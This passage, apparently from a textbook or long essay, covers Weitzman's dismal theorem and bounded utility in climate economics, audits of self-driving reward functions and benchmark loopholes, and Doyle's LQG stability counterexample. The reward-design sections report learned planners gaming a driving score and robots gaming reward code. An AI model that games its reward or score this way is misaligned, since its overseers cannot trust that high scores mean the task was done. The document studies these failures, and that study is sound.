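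Marginal utility at the floor is about 10,000 if λ is 100, and about a million if λ is 1,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the floor therefore adds about 1 to the price in the first case and about 100 in the second, before discounting. Nobody knows which value of λ is right for a civilisation, so the price is unreliable even though it is finite.

### How fat a tail it takes

Nordhaus reduced the argument to two numbers. Suppose that near zero the probability density of consumption is proportional to c^k, where a lower k means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, utility near zero is proportional to −c^(1−α), and multiplying it by the density gives −c^(k+1−α). The integral of a power of c down to zero is finite only if the exponent is greater than −1, so expected utility is finite only if

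k + 2 − α > 0.

Marginal utility, c^(−α), is one power steeper, so its expected value is finite only if

k + 1 − α > 0.

In the table, consumption c lies between 0 and 1 and has density (k + 1)c^k. The last two columns show how much outcomes above a cut-off contribute to expected marginal utility.

| k | α | Expected utility | Expected marginal utility | Part from c above 0.01 | Part from c above 0.0001 |
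|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | Finite | 6 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | Finite | Infinite | 36 | 396 |
| 1 | 3.5 | Minus infinity | Infinite | 1,332 | 1,333,332 |

In the first row, ignoring the worst outcomes barely changes the answer. In the second, outcomes with a total probability of 1 in 10,000 raise the answer from 36 to 396. So the dismal theorem needs a tail that is fat relative to the curvature of the utility function. Weitzman's tail is much fatter than any in the table, because his power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. Going from a thousandth of today's consumption to a millionth only doubles the fall in the logarithm, so the probability declines more slowly than any positive power of c, and no positive α is low enough to keep the price finite.

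### The asteroid and the ice cores

Nordhaus objects to both the utility function and the tail. Suppose there is a tiny probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth and reduce consumption to zero, and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Nordhaus points out that under CRRA utility with α above 1, the world should pay even if the probability were 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves like this, and the axioms behind expected utility don't require it to. A utility of minus infinity at zero consumption violates the continuity axiom, so someone who assigns it can no longer appeal to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

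His evidence on the tail comes partly from ice cores, which show that carbon dioxide and temperature have risen and fallen together for 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide overstates how much warming the gas causes. The regression therefore gives an upper limit, and he proposes cutting off the distribution at around 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He also criticises Weitzman for averaging the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies. If the studies are even partly independent, pooling them should give a narrower distribution than a typical study does.

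Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, give a reason to doubt the last point. Climate models share many features and researchers calibrate them on related data, so their results depend on one another to a degree nobody can measure. Studies disagree mostly about high values, which the data barely constrain.

Nordhaus then examines 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods in the economic history of 188 countries and finds that output per head fell by more than half in about 1% of them. The probability that a country's output falls below a fraction c of its previous level is roughly proportional to c^4.2 across all large declines, and to c^2.4 among the very worst. Taking 3 as a representative exponent, he concludes that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if α were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally assume. However,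 his exponents describe cumulative probabilities, and the exponent of the density is one lower, so an estimate of 3 means that k is 2 and the threshold for α is 3. For the worst collapses the threshold is about 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, so it could be below the value of 2 that he uses for α. A country in collapse can also trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them, which the world as a whole cannot do.

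Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already replied to an earlier version of these arguments. He accepts that anyone can remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but objects that the answer then depends on details of the change that nobody can justify. He adds that Nordhaus uses CRRA in all his own models, so Nordhaus's attack on it concedes that his own results may depend on an arbitrary choice. The results may also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to represent damage. In DICE, warming reduces consumption by a percentage, so a richer world can make up for it fairly easily. If warming instead subtracts directly from utility, with α still at 2, the recommended emission cuts become much stricter, even with no uncertainty in the model.

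The criticism of CRRA is only partly fair. In Nordhaus's main projections, consumption never comes near zero, and a bounded function that matches CRRA at ordinary levels would lead to similar policy advice. Ikefuji and colleagues tested such a function in a simplified DICE without uncertainty and found warming of 3.3°C in 2155, compared with 3.2°C under CRRA. CRRA becomes a problem when the modeller adds a chance of catastrophe.

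### From a price to a policy

Nordhaus also objects that Weitzman's model contains no policies to compare. Infinite expected marginal utility from the first unit of future consumption does not mean that people should give up all their present consumption. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, confirms this for the case in which people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Any transfer guarantees that future consumption will be at least that large, which makes expected marginal utility finite, and the best transfer is some fraction of present consumption.

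Cutting emissions offers no such guarantee, because much of the carbon dioxide already emitted will stay in the air for a very long time. Weitzman estimates that about a third of any addition remains after 100 years and a fifth after 1,000. Millner therefore extends the theorem to a choice among policies that change the odds of extreme warming but may not eliminate it. Suppose that for large amounts of warming T, the probability density falls as T^(−g), where g may depend on the policy, and consumption falls as T^(−γ). The utility loss then grows as T^(γ(α−1)). Multiplying the loss by the density and integrating gives a finite total only if

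g > 1 + γ(α − 1).

In a simple climate model by Roe and Baker, a doubling of carbon dioxide causes about 1.2°C of warming without feedbacks. Feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker water, change this to 1.2/(1 − f)°C, where f is their total strength. The warming is 3°C if f is 0.6, 6°C if f is 0.8 and 12°C if f is 0.9. Even when f has a normal distribution, the warming has a fat tail with g equal to 2.

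In DICE, γ is 2, so expected utility is finite only if α is below 1.5. Weitzman has proposed a steeper damage function with γ at about 6.7, which lowers the threshold to 1.15. At Nordhaus's α of 2, expected utility is minus infinity even with the milder damage function. The loss grows as T² and the density falls as T^(−2), so each further degree of possible warming adds about as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total is infinite. If a stricter policy raises g enough to make expected utility finite, a planner should adopt a policy at least that strict. If g is 2 under every policy, they all have an expected utility of minus infinity and can't be ranked by it. The planner could ignore warming above some limit and then gradually raise the limit, but Millner shows that the only policy this method could select is spending everything on abatement.

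Millner also gives a physical argument against such fat tails. Climate sensitivity measures warming after the climate has fully adjusted, which takes longer when sensitivity is higher. In a simple model of this delay, warming at any given date has an upper limit even if sensitivity has none. But he doesn't think this solves the problem with CRRA. The usual damage functions leave people with some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption actually falls to zero at some lower temperature, and there is any chance of warming that far, expected utility is minus infinity for every α of 1 or more, with or without a fat tail.

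### Putting a floor under utility

The remaining option is to change the utility function. Millner proposes one that economists already use in finance, harmonic absolute risk aversion. With α at 2, it can be written as

U(c) = −1/(ν + c/2).

When ν is zero, this function is CRRA. For any positive ν, utility at zero consumption is finite, at −1/ν. In an example with a very fat tail and α = 4, the price of a sure future unit falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, and changes little after that. Millner therefore suggests that a ν above 1 might be a good choice. He also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that if utility is bounded, changing two policies' results in events of sufficiently small probability does not affect which policy is preferred. He concludes that the tail no longer matters for choosing a policy, even if ν is tiny.

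This conclusion is too strong, because how small the probability must be depends on ν. Suppose deflecting Nordhaus's asteroid would cost a tenth of the world's consumption, and an impact would leave nothing. With ν at one millionth, the formula above implies that deflection is worth paying for if the chance of impact is greater than about 1 in 4.5 million. The threshold rises to about 1 in 4,500 with ν at 0.001, and to about 7% with ν at 1. A planner who chose ν = 1 for its stable results would therefore accept a 6% chance of losing everything rather than give up a tenth of consumption. Many people would find this as absurd as paying $10 trillion to avoid a risk of 10^(−1,000,000).

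The choice of ν is therefore a judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be, and Millner says that this ethical question remains after the mathematics is repaired. Asking people how much they would pay may not answer it. In his example, everyone has a bounded utility function, but people differ in how cautious they are, with no upper limit. When their utilities are added up, a tiny minority of extremely cautious people can make the total minus infinity at a positive level of consumption. But this result depends on how the utilities are scaled. Rescaling each person's function to run from 0 to 1 would keep the total finite without changing anyone's preferences. Millner also points out that a catastrophe would change how many people exist. Weitzman's formula in effect counts only the average utility of those alive, so it is hard to apply if nobody survives.

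Utility that is unbounded above causes the opposite problem. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first toss contributes ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected payoff, the second ¼ × $4 = $1, and every later toss another $1, so the total is infinite. Someone whose utility is linear in money should give up everything she owns to play once, although she has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. Under logarithmic utility, the game is worth the same as a sure $4, but raising the prizes to e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on makes its expected utility infinite again. As Millner notes, the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for every utility function unbounded above, some version of the game has infinite expected utility. The infinite value comes entirely from prizes that no casino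 could pay. If the casino can pay at most $2³⁰, about $1.07 billion, the expected payoff is $31.

Ikefuji and colleagues conclude that economists should choose the utility function and the probability distribution together. Expected utility is finite for every possible distribution only if the utility function is bounded. For the price of a sure future unit, they prove a different condition, which applies to functions with the usual kind of risk aversion. The ratio −U″(c)/U′(c), which measures aversion to bets of a fixed size, must have a finite integral near zero. Under CRRA the ratio is α/c, whose integral is infinite. They propose what they call Pareto utility,

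U(c) = 1 − (λ/(c + λ))^q,

where λ and q are positive constants. The ratio is then (q + 1)/(c + λ), which stays finite at zero. At high consumption the function behaves much like CRRA.

They put this function into a two-period version of their simplified DICE model and added random shocks to output. Under CRRA, expected welfare falls to minus infinity when Student-t shocks replace normal ones. Under Pareto utility, the same change hardly affects the recommended policy. With large shocks, the recommended first-period emissions cut goes from 8.59% to 8.61%, and consumption rises by about 0.2%. They take this as evidence against Weitzman's claim that any repair must leave the answer fragile.

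The result is reassuring about small changes to the distribution but less informative about climate catastrophes. In their model a shock reduces output by the same proportion at any temperature, so cutting emissions does not make the worst shocks rarer. This helps explain why larger shocks lead the planner to invest more and cut emissions less. *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2012) instead keeps CRRA and uses a flexible family of distributions for which expected utility always exists. This approach works only if the true tail is no fatter than the family allows.

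### One number for time, inequality and risk

Even without a catastrophe, α has a large effect on climate policy. Economists often summarise their advice as the social cost of carbon, the damage in today's money from emitting one more tonne. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, explain that under CRRA, α determines how to weigh damage across time, across countries and across possible outcomes. In each case, a dollar of damage to someone with consumption c counts as much as (c₀/c)^α dollars of damage to a reference person today with consumption c₀.

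A higher α gives less weight to losses for people richer than the reference person and more weight to losses for people who are poorer. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about 7.2 times as rich in a century. A $100 loss to one of them then counts for about $14 today if α is 1, and about $2 if α is 2. But the same loss to someone alive today who consumes a tenth as much as the reference person counts for $1,000 if α is 1 and $10,000 if α is 2. Losses to future people also count for more in scenarios where those people are poor.

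In practice many modellers keep only the first effect. Most use average consumption for the whole world, which removes inequality from the calculation, and many also average over future scenarios before applying the utility function, which removes risk aversion. Zito Guerriero and colleagues reviewed 515 studies and found that almost 40% of those published from 2000 to 2005 gave extra weight to losses in poorer regions, compared with under 5% of those from 2020 to 2025. With inequality and risk left out, a higher α mainly makes damage to a richer future count for less. Consistent with this, *Meta-emulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of estimates of the social cost, finds that raising α by 1 is associated with a median social cost that is $76 lower per tonne of carbon, or about $21 lower per tonne of carbon dioxide.

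People's preferences don't determine which α to use either, because the social cost of carbon depends on whether the analyst averages the preferences or the costs calculated from them. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) reports a social cost of $5.40 per tonne of carbon for a planner with the average person's preferences. Calculating a separate social cost for each set of preferences and then averaging those costs gives $30.50.

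A planner who raises α out of concern about catastrophes can therefore end up with a lower carbon price if her model includes steady growth but no catastrophes. Some economists avoid this by using separate parameters for time, inequality and risk. They then have to justify three values and explain why they treat a poor person in an unlucky future differently from an equally poor person alive today.

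## Reward functions for self-driving cars

Engineers who train a self-driving car usually write their own formula for utility, whereas climate economists can start from a standard one. The engineers' formula has to put progress, safety, comfort and traffic law on a single scale. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and the total over a trip is the trip's utility. A well-trained program will therefore trade crashes against progress at the rate set by these numbers, even if the engineers never worked out that rate.

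*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2021) audits the reward functions in 19 published papers on learned driving. Knox and colleagues studied ten of these in detail and had enough information to score whole trips for nine of the ten. Their two main tests require only arithmetic, without a simulator or any training.

### Ranking a crash against a parked car

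A car could reach its destination safely, stay parked, or drive normally until it crashes about halfway there. Nearly everybody would rank the safe trip first and the crash last, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher score than staying parked.

A car can score higher by crashing than by staying parked if it earns more points before the crash than the crash deducts. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points at a steady rate and a crash deducts 40. A car that crashes at the midpoint has earned 50 points and ends with 10, while a parked car has none. A designer who looks only at the penalty sees that it is large and may not notice that the car has already earned more than that by the time it crashes.

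### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

A function can rank the three trips correctly and still put far too little weight on safety. Raise the penalty in the example to 100. The crash trip now scores −50, below the parked car's 0, so the order is right. But if a driver completes a third of her trips and crashes halfway through the rest, her average score is

⅓ × 100 + ⅔ × (−50) = 0,

the same as staying parked. For every three trips she drives 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km and crashes twice, which is one crash per 10 km. Anyone who crashes less often than that does better, under this function, by driving than by leaving the car at home.

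Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. It is the von Neumann–Morgenstern method of measuring utility run backwards: the auditor takes the numbers as given, calculates the gamble they imply, and asks whether anybody would accept it. When reward builds up steadily with distance, there is a shortcut:

kilometres per crash at the indifference point = crash penalty ÷ points per kilometre.

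The example awards 10 points per kilometre, so 10 km of driving offsets a crash penalty of 100 points. To require 500,000 km per crash, the penalty must be 5,000,000 points. That is less extravagant than it looks beside a trip worth 100 points. If the trip is worth $20 to the passenger, the larger penalty values a crash at $1 million, whereas the original valued it at $20.

Under all nine functions, driving scored higher than staying parked even for a car that crashed as often as a drunk teenager. The strictest function broke even at about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk teenagers. Such tolerance for crashes may be reasonable in one of the nine, which was written for a racing game where hitting a wall does little more than lose time, but not in the other eight.

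Even with an indifference point of 10 km, the trained car won't necessarily crash every 10 km, because each crash still loses points and the program will avoid one if it can do so without losing any. The weak penalty matters when avoiding a crash means giving up points. Suppose the car is halfway through its trip, and waiting for a proper gap in traffic would lose it 10 points. A crash would lose it 150 points: the 100-point penalty and the 50 points it had yet to earn. Pulling out at once therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of a crash is below 10/150, or 1 in 15. With a penalty of 5,000,000, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 500,000.

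### The same arithmetic on newer functions

More recent reward functions tend to rank outcomes in the right order. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), for example, gives 25 points for arriving, and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts between 1 and 4 for a crash at 10 metres per second, depending on a weight drawn at random during training.

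Other teams train directly on a benchmark score. The Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, grades a four-second driving plan from 0 to 1. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the formula:

PDMS = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

A clean drive with full progress scores 1, and an at-fault crash with another road user scores 0. A car that stays parked when it could have moved scores 0 for progress but gets full marks on the other two terms, for a total of 7/12.

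| Reward function | Clean drive | Parked | Crash | Break-even chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, penalty 100 | 100 | 0 | −50 | 67% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian | 25 | 0 | −15 | 63% |
| PDMS, per four-second plan | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 42% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, heaviest penalty at 10 m/s | 1 | 0 | −4 | 20% |
| Example, penalty 5,000,000 | 100 | 0 | −4,999,950 | 0.002% |

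The figures for the two published rewards count only the terms for arriving and crashing, and assume that a crash ends the trip. Including the smaller rewards for speed and progress would change the figures somewhat. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* is also about controlling rare risks, so its system may optimise more than this reward. Even so, all three published functions pass the ordering test while allowing a crash rate that no passenger would accept. The PDMS figure is the most striking because it applies to every four seconds of driving. At 36 km/h, a car covers 40 metres in that time, so the break-even rate is about one crash every 100 metres. To lower the break-even rate to one crash per 500,000 km, a crash would have to score about −5 million instead of 0.

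A few functions may not be representative, and some designers have clearly considered how a car can offset a penalty with other rewards. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) replaces all the reward from the 3.2-second stretch in which a crash happens with −5, so no progress within that stretch can compensate for the crash. But the car keeps its reward from earlier stretches, so a long enough drive that ends in a crash can still have a higher total reward than staying parked.

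### Reward shaping

Many of the extra terms in these functions reward behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This is called reward shaping. It helps because a program rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it gets a reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) cites the Knox audit as evidence that shaping is common in learned driving. It remains common. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), for example, describes a reward at every time step for being near the centre of the road, provided the car points roughly along it.

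Shaping changes the utility function unless the designer takes care. A car rewarded for its lane position has an incentive to hold that position even when it should swerve around a cyclist. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces many such failures to reward functions that mix what people want with ways of getting it.

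There is a safe form, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), such as a measure of closeness to the goal, and adds to the ordinary reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. If γ is 1, the bicycle gains potential on the half of the circle that approaches the goal and loses exactly as much on the other half. With γ below 1, the additions over an endless run sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every way of driving from the same start gets the same total addition, so the ranking cannot change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this holds for all probability distributions over trips if and only if they share the same distribution of starting states. For a trip that ends, the designer also has to set the potential of the final state to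 zero.

### Loopholes

The circling bicycle exploited a loophole, a way of scoring well that defeats the purpose of the score. Loopholes are easiest to close before training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two loopholes in a score that compares a planned path with paths graded by human raters. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a plan could go anywhere in between. It also uses whichever rater's path gives the best result, so a program could learn to match the easiest one. For training, the designers instead check the position every second and combine the raters' paths with weights that the program cannot influence.

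Some loopholes are not visible in the formula. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses an extended version of PDMS to score plans against recordings of human driving. The researchers wrote a deliberately bad driving program that goes straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. It scored 79.6 out of 100 over 12,146 scenes, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0.

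NAVSIM has a forgiveness rule. If the human driver in the recording broke a rule of the road, a plan that breaks the same rule loses no points, which seems fair when, for example, the map is wrong. But in one documented software set-up, a numerical fault in the velocity calculation sent the simulated cars kilometres off the road. The fault affected the human replay too, so the scorer recorded a human failure in almost every scene and did not penalise the same failure in any plan. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human replay scored 88.9 and the blind driver 13.3. Replacing only the faulty solver and keeping the forgiveness rule also put the blind driver back in last place. Running a driver that should have failed revealed a problem that reading the scoring rule would not have.

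### Missing attributes and Goodhart's law

A reward function can also omit something people care about. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards often ignore context, although the right speed or distance depends on the situation. PDMS gives no weight to whether the car is driving in the right direction for its lane. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this omission by shifting 42 planned paths sideways, so that the car travelled against its lane's direction for 8.8 metres on average, while keeping the scored properties nearly equal. The average score changed by about 0.00002.

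An omission like this may do little harm while people use the score only to compare drivers. Planners that imitate humans mostly keep to the correct side, so high scores go with good driving. Once a program optimises the score, it looks for plans that no human would have produced, and high scores may no longer go with good driving. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The problem resembles the optimiser's curse, but that curse comes from noise, which more data would reduce, while no amount of data about PDMS will make it respond to lane direction.

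Zhu and colleagues compared seven planners before and after optimisation, mostly by reinforcement learning. The average PDMS rose in all seven, though only trivially in one, but lane keeping got worse in six. In the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive, the score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and the jitter in the planned heading more than tripled. The exception was NoRD, whose score rose by 0.108 and whose lane keeping and direction both improved. It had started from a much weaker driver, so it had more room to improve on everything at once. Optimisation therefore doesn't always lead to the problem described by Goodhart's law.

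Some of the gains also depended on the simulator. When a controller tracked and smoothed the plan, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen-Drive planner's score from 0.697 to 0.834. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the same training lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.398, and the car left the road 111 times, up from 26. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may have been hiding erratic plans, though they have not isolated the cause.

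### Tuning by trial and error

Designers commonly set the weights by writing a reward function, training a program on it, watching the result, and changing the function if they dislike what they see. Knox and colleagues count this practice among the faults their checks should catch. The weights end up suited to one learning algorithm and one simulator, a problem that Muslimani and colleagues call reward overfitting. The designer also corrects only the failures she sees. If she watches a hundred trips, she cannot reliably distinguish a car that crashes once in a thousand trips from one that crashes once in a million.

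Language models can now run this loop, writing reward functions as code and revising them after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's built-in reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but other people would probably agree about the hopping. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automation makes the loop faster, but it will find a good reward function only if the score that guides it is sound.

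### Heavy penalties and cars that refuse to move

Designers defend small crash penalties on the grounds that a heavy one teaches the car not to move. Experiments seem to support this. *DriveMind* (2025) includes a baseline whose reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the trained cars slow almost to a standstill. But the cause is a missing attribute rather than a heavy penalty, since nothing in the function rewards driving and parking is therefore the best possible policy.

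The defence is stronger when the function rewards progress. A learning car that crashes every kilometre should stay parked under either penalty in the worked example. With a penalty of 100, driving becomes worthwhile once the car manages 10 km between crashes, which it may reach by luck and a little practice. With a penalty of 5,000,000, it needs 500,000 km between crashes, and it gets no practice once it has learned to stay parked.

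Knox and colleagues reply that this is a learning problem, which designers should solve by changing the learning method, leaving the reward function to express what people want. A car that cannot drive safely ought to stay parked. Designers can get it moving in several ways without reducing the penalty for crashes. Most of the planners that Zhu and colleagues tested had learned to imitate human drivers before reinforcement learning began. Potential-based shaping can reward early progress without changing the ranking of policies. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes systems that impose safety limits as constraints, and one that trains separate programs for safety and speed and gives safety priority.

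The reply is right about what the reward should represent, but a correct penalty creates a statistical problem. At one crash per 500,000 km, a test of 10,000 trips of 10 km has about an 82% chance of containing no crash, and the average score is then 100. A single crash would lower it to about −400. The average is therefore almost useless for judging whether the car meets the standard, for the same reason that a rare catastrophe dominated the climate calculations. A team may reasonably train with a smaller penalty, provided it keeps the true function separate, reports results under both, and estimates the crash rate directly before deciding whether the car is fit for the road.

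### Checking a utility function before optimising it

Little in the audit is specific to cars, and Knox and colleagues say that their checks apply to cost functions and performance measures generally. Before optimising a utility function, a designer can work out what it should contain. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing the aims of the task and asking why each one matters. The reason to avoid traffic, for example, is to save time, so the function should count minutes rather than traffic jams. Each remaining aim then needs a measure. If a term rewards a means rather than an end, the designer should remove it or convert it into potential-based shaping.

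The next step is to score a few complete outcomes whose order nobody disputes, including doing nothing and a disaster that follows partial success. Muslimani and colleagues measure how closely the reward function's ranking matches a person's, from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for perfect agreement. In their example, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, so a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash averages 4. A person who would rather stay parked than take that gamble agrees with the function on five of the six possible comparisons, which gives a measure of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In a study, 11 practitioners were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that trained well when they had this number. But the measure weights every comparison equally, even though the one mismatch here determines how dangerously the car may drive.

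That is why the indifference points need a separate calculation, in units that people can judge, such as kilometres per crash or deaths per year. The asteroid check on Millner's bounded utility function was a calculation of this kind. The calculation should also include the discount factor and the point at which a run ends. *Beyond Policy Support* uses a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, so a crash one minute away counts for about a quarter of 1% as much as a crash now.

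If an indifference point is unacceptable, the designer can set the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Shi and Knox pick each question so that either answer rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights, which keeps the number of questions roughly proportional to the number of terms in the reward function. If the answers still leave a range of weights, the designer can plan with several candidate reward functions instead of one.

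Before training, the designer should also test some policies that ought to score badly, such as a blind driver or a robot that rocks in place. If any of them scores well, she should find out why. Optimisation may still exploit an unforeseen loophole, so she should keep some measures of good performance out of the reward and check them after training. Lane direction would have been a good measure to hold back in this way for a planner trained on PDMS.

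## The optimal controller with no guaranteed stability margin

Even with a well-chosen cost function, optimisation can produce a dangerous design if the model of the machine is slightly wrong. Control engineers learned this in the 1970s from a method that calculates the best controller exactly, without training or trial and error.

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing and adjusts its input in response. An autopilot, for example, compares a ship's heading with its course and turns the rudder to reduce the difference. Engineers call the machine the plant. Its state is the set of numbers that describe its present condition, such as heading and rate of turn. Feedback can also make errors worse. If the rudder turns the ship more sharply than the designer expected, the system may become unstable, with each correction overshooting by more than the last and the ship swinging from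 side to side.

The standard problem in optimal control is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. The plant follows linear equations, random Gaussian disturbances act on it, and sensors give noisy readings of part of its state. The designer wants to minimise the long-run average of a quadratic cost. For a plant with one state x and one input u, the cost is qx² + u², where q sets how much errors matter compared with control effort.

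The quadratic form makes the algebra easy. The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with the measurements, and a regulator multiplies the estimates by fixed numbers, called gains, to produce the input. The designer can calculate the two parts separately, and the regulator's gains are the same as they would be if the sensors measured the whole state perfectly.

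### Gain margins when sensors measure the whole state

Suppose the input that reaches the plant is m times what the controller commands. The designer expects m to be 1, but an actuator 10% stronger than expected makes it 1.1. The gain margin is the range of m around 1 over which the system stays stable. The phase margin is a similar allowance for delay, measured in degrees of a cycle. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes American military specifications that require both margins in the flight controls of piloted aircraft. The margins allow for modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear and mistakes in maintenance.

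If the sensors measure the whole state, the optimal controller automatically has good margins. Take a plant with x′ = x + u, where x′ is the rate of change of x per second. Without control, any error grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. Minimising the average of qx² + u² gives u = −kx, with k = 1 + √(1 + q). If the actual gain is m times the intended gain, x′ = (1 − mk)x, so the system is stable if m is greater than 1/k. Since k is at least 2 for any q, the system remains stable if the gain falls by half or rises by any amount.

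The same gain limits, from one half to infinity, hold for any number of states, along with a phase margin of at least 60°. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that with several inputs, the guarantee also requires a cost function without cross terms between the inputs. The guarantee applies only to controllers that act continuously. If q is small and a digital controller acts once a second on an error that would otherwise grow tenfold in that time, the controller tolerates gains only from about 0.91 to 1.11.

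Engineers rarely have sensors for every state, and early attempts to use LQG control on realistic problems went badly. In *Editorial*, Safonov and Fan (1997) recall a classified design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that engineers needed "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify what the theory recommended.

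### Doyle's two-state example

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled whether any margin is guaranteed once a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. The whole abstract reads "There are none." Doyle's counterexample has two states and one sensor:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here y is the measurement, v is measurement noise of intensity 1, and w is a random disturbance of intensity σ. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator sets u to −f times the sum of the two estimated states. The filter compares each measurement with its prediction and corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference, where

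f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If sensors measured both states, the system would be stable whenever m was greater than 2/f. Since f is at least 4, the plant could again lose half its gain. With the filter in place, stability depends on the roots of

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + 1 − (m − 1)df.

Each root is a rate of growth or decay, and the system is stable only if every root has a negative real part. This requires all the coefficients to be positive. The last coefficient gives an upper limit on m, and the one before it gives a lower limit:

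m < 1 + 1/(df)

m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df)

As q and σ approach zero, d and f approach 4, and the limits approach 0.875 and 1.0625. So an actuator 7% stronger than expected will destabilise this plant whatever weights the designer chooses.

These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The full stability test, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, gives the same upper limit but a lower limit closer to 1.

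| q and σ (equal) | Lower limit from the simple condition | Lower limit from the full test | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.875 | 0.924 | 1.0625 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.921 | 1.056 |
| 60 | 0.920 | 0.930 | 1.010 |
| 9,600 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1.0001 |

Both limits approach 1 as q and σ grow together. If only one grows, only the upper limit approaches 1. With q at 1 and σ at a trillion, for example, the range is 0.904 to 1.0000002. A designer who raises q to get more accurate control, or raises σ to prepare for stronger disturbances, therefore leaves less room for extra gain. Doyle remarks that engineers had often made these changes hoping to make a system less sensitive.

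*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version for a digital controller, which becomes unstable if the gain falls by 2% or rises by 0.07%. Some LQG controllers are less sensitive. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that every LQG controller tolerates some error in the model, but how much depends on the plant and weights. This is consistent with Doyle's result, which rules out only a margin that holds for all of them.

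### Why optimality gives no protection

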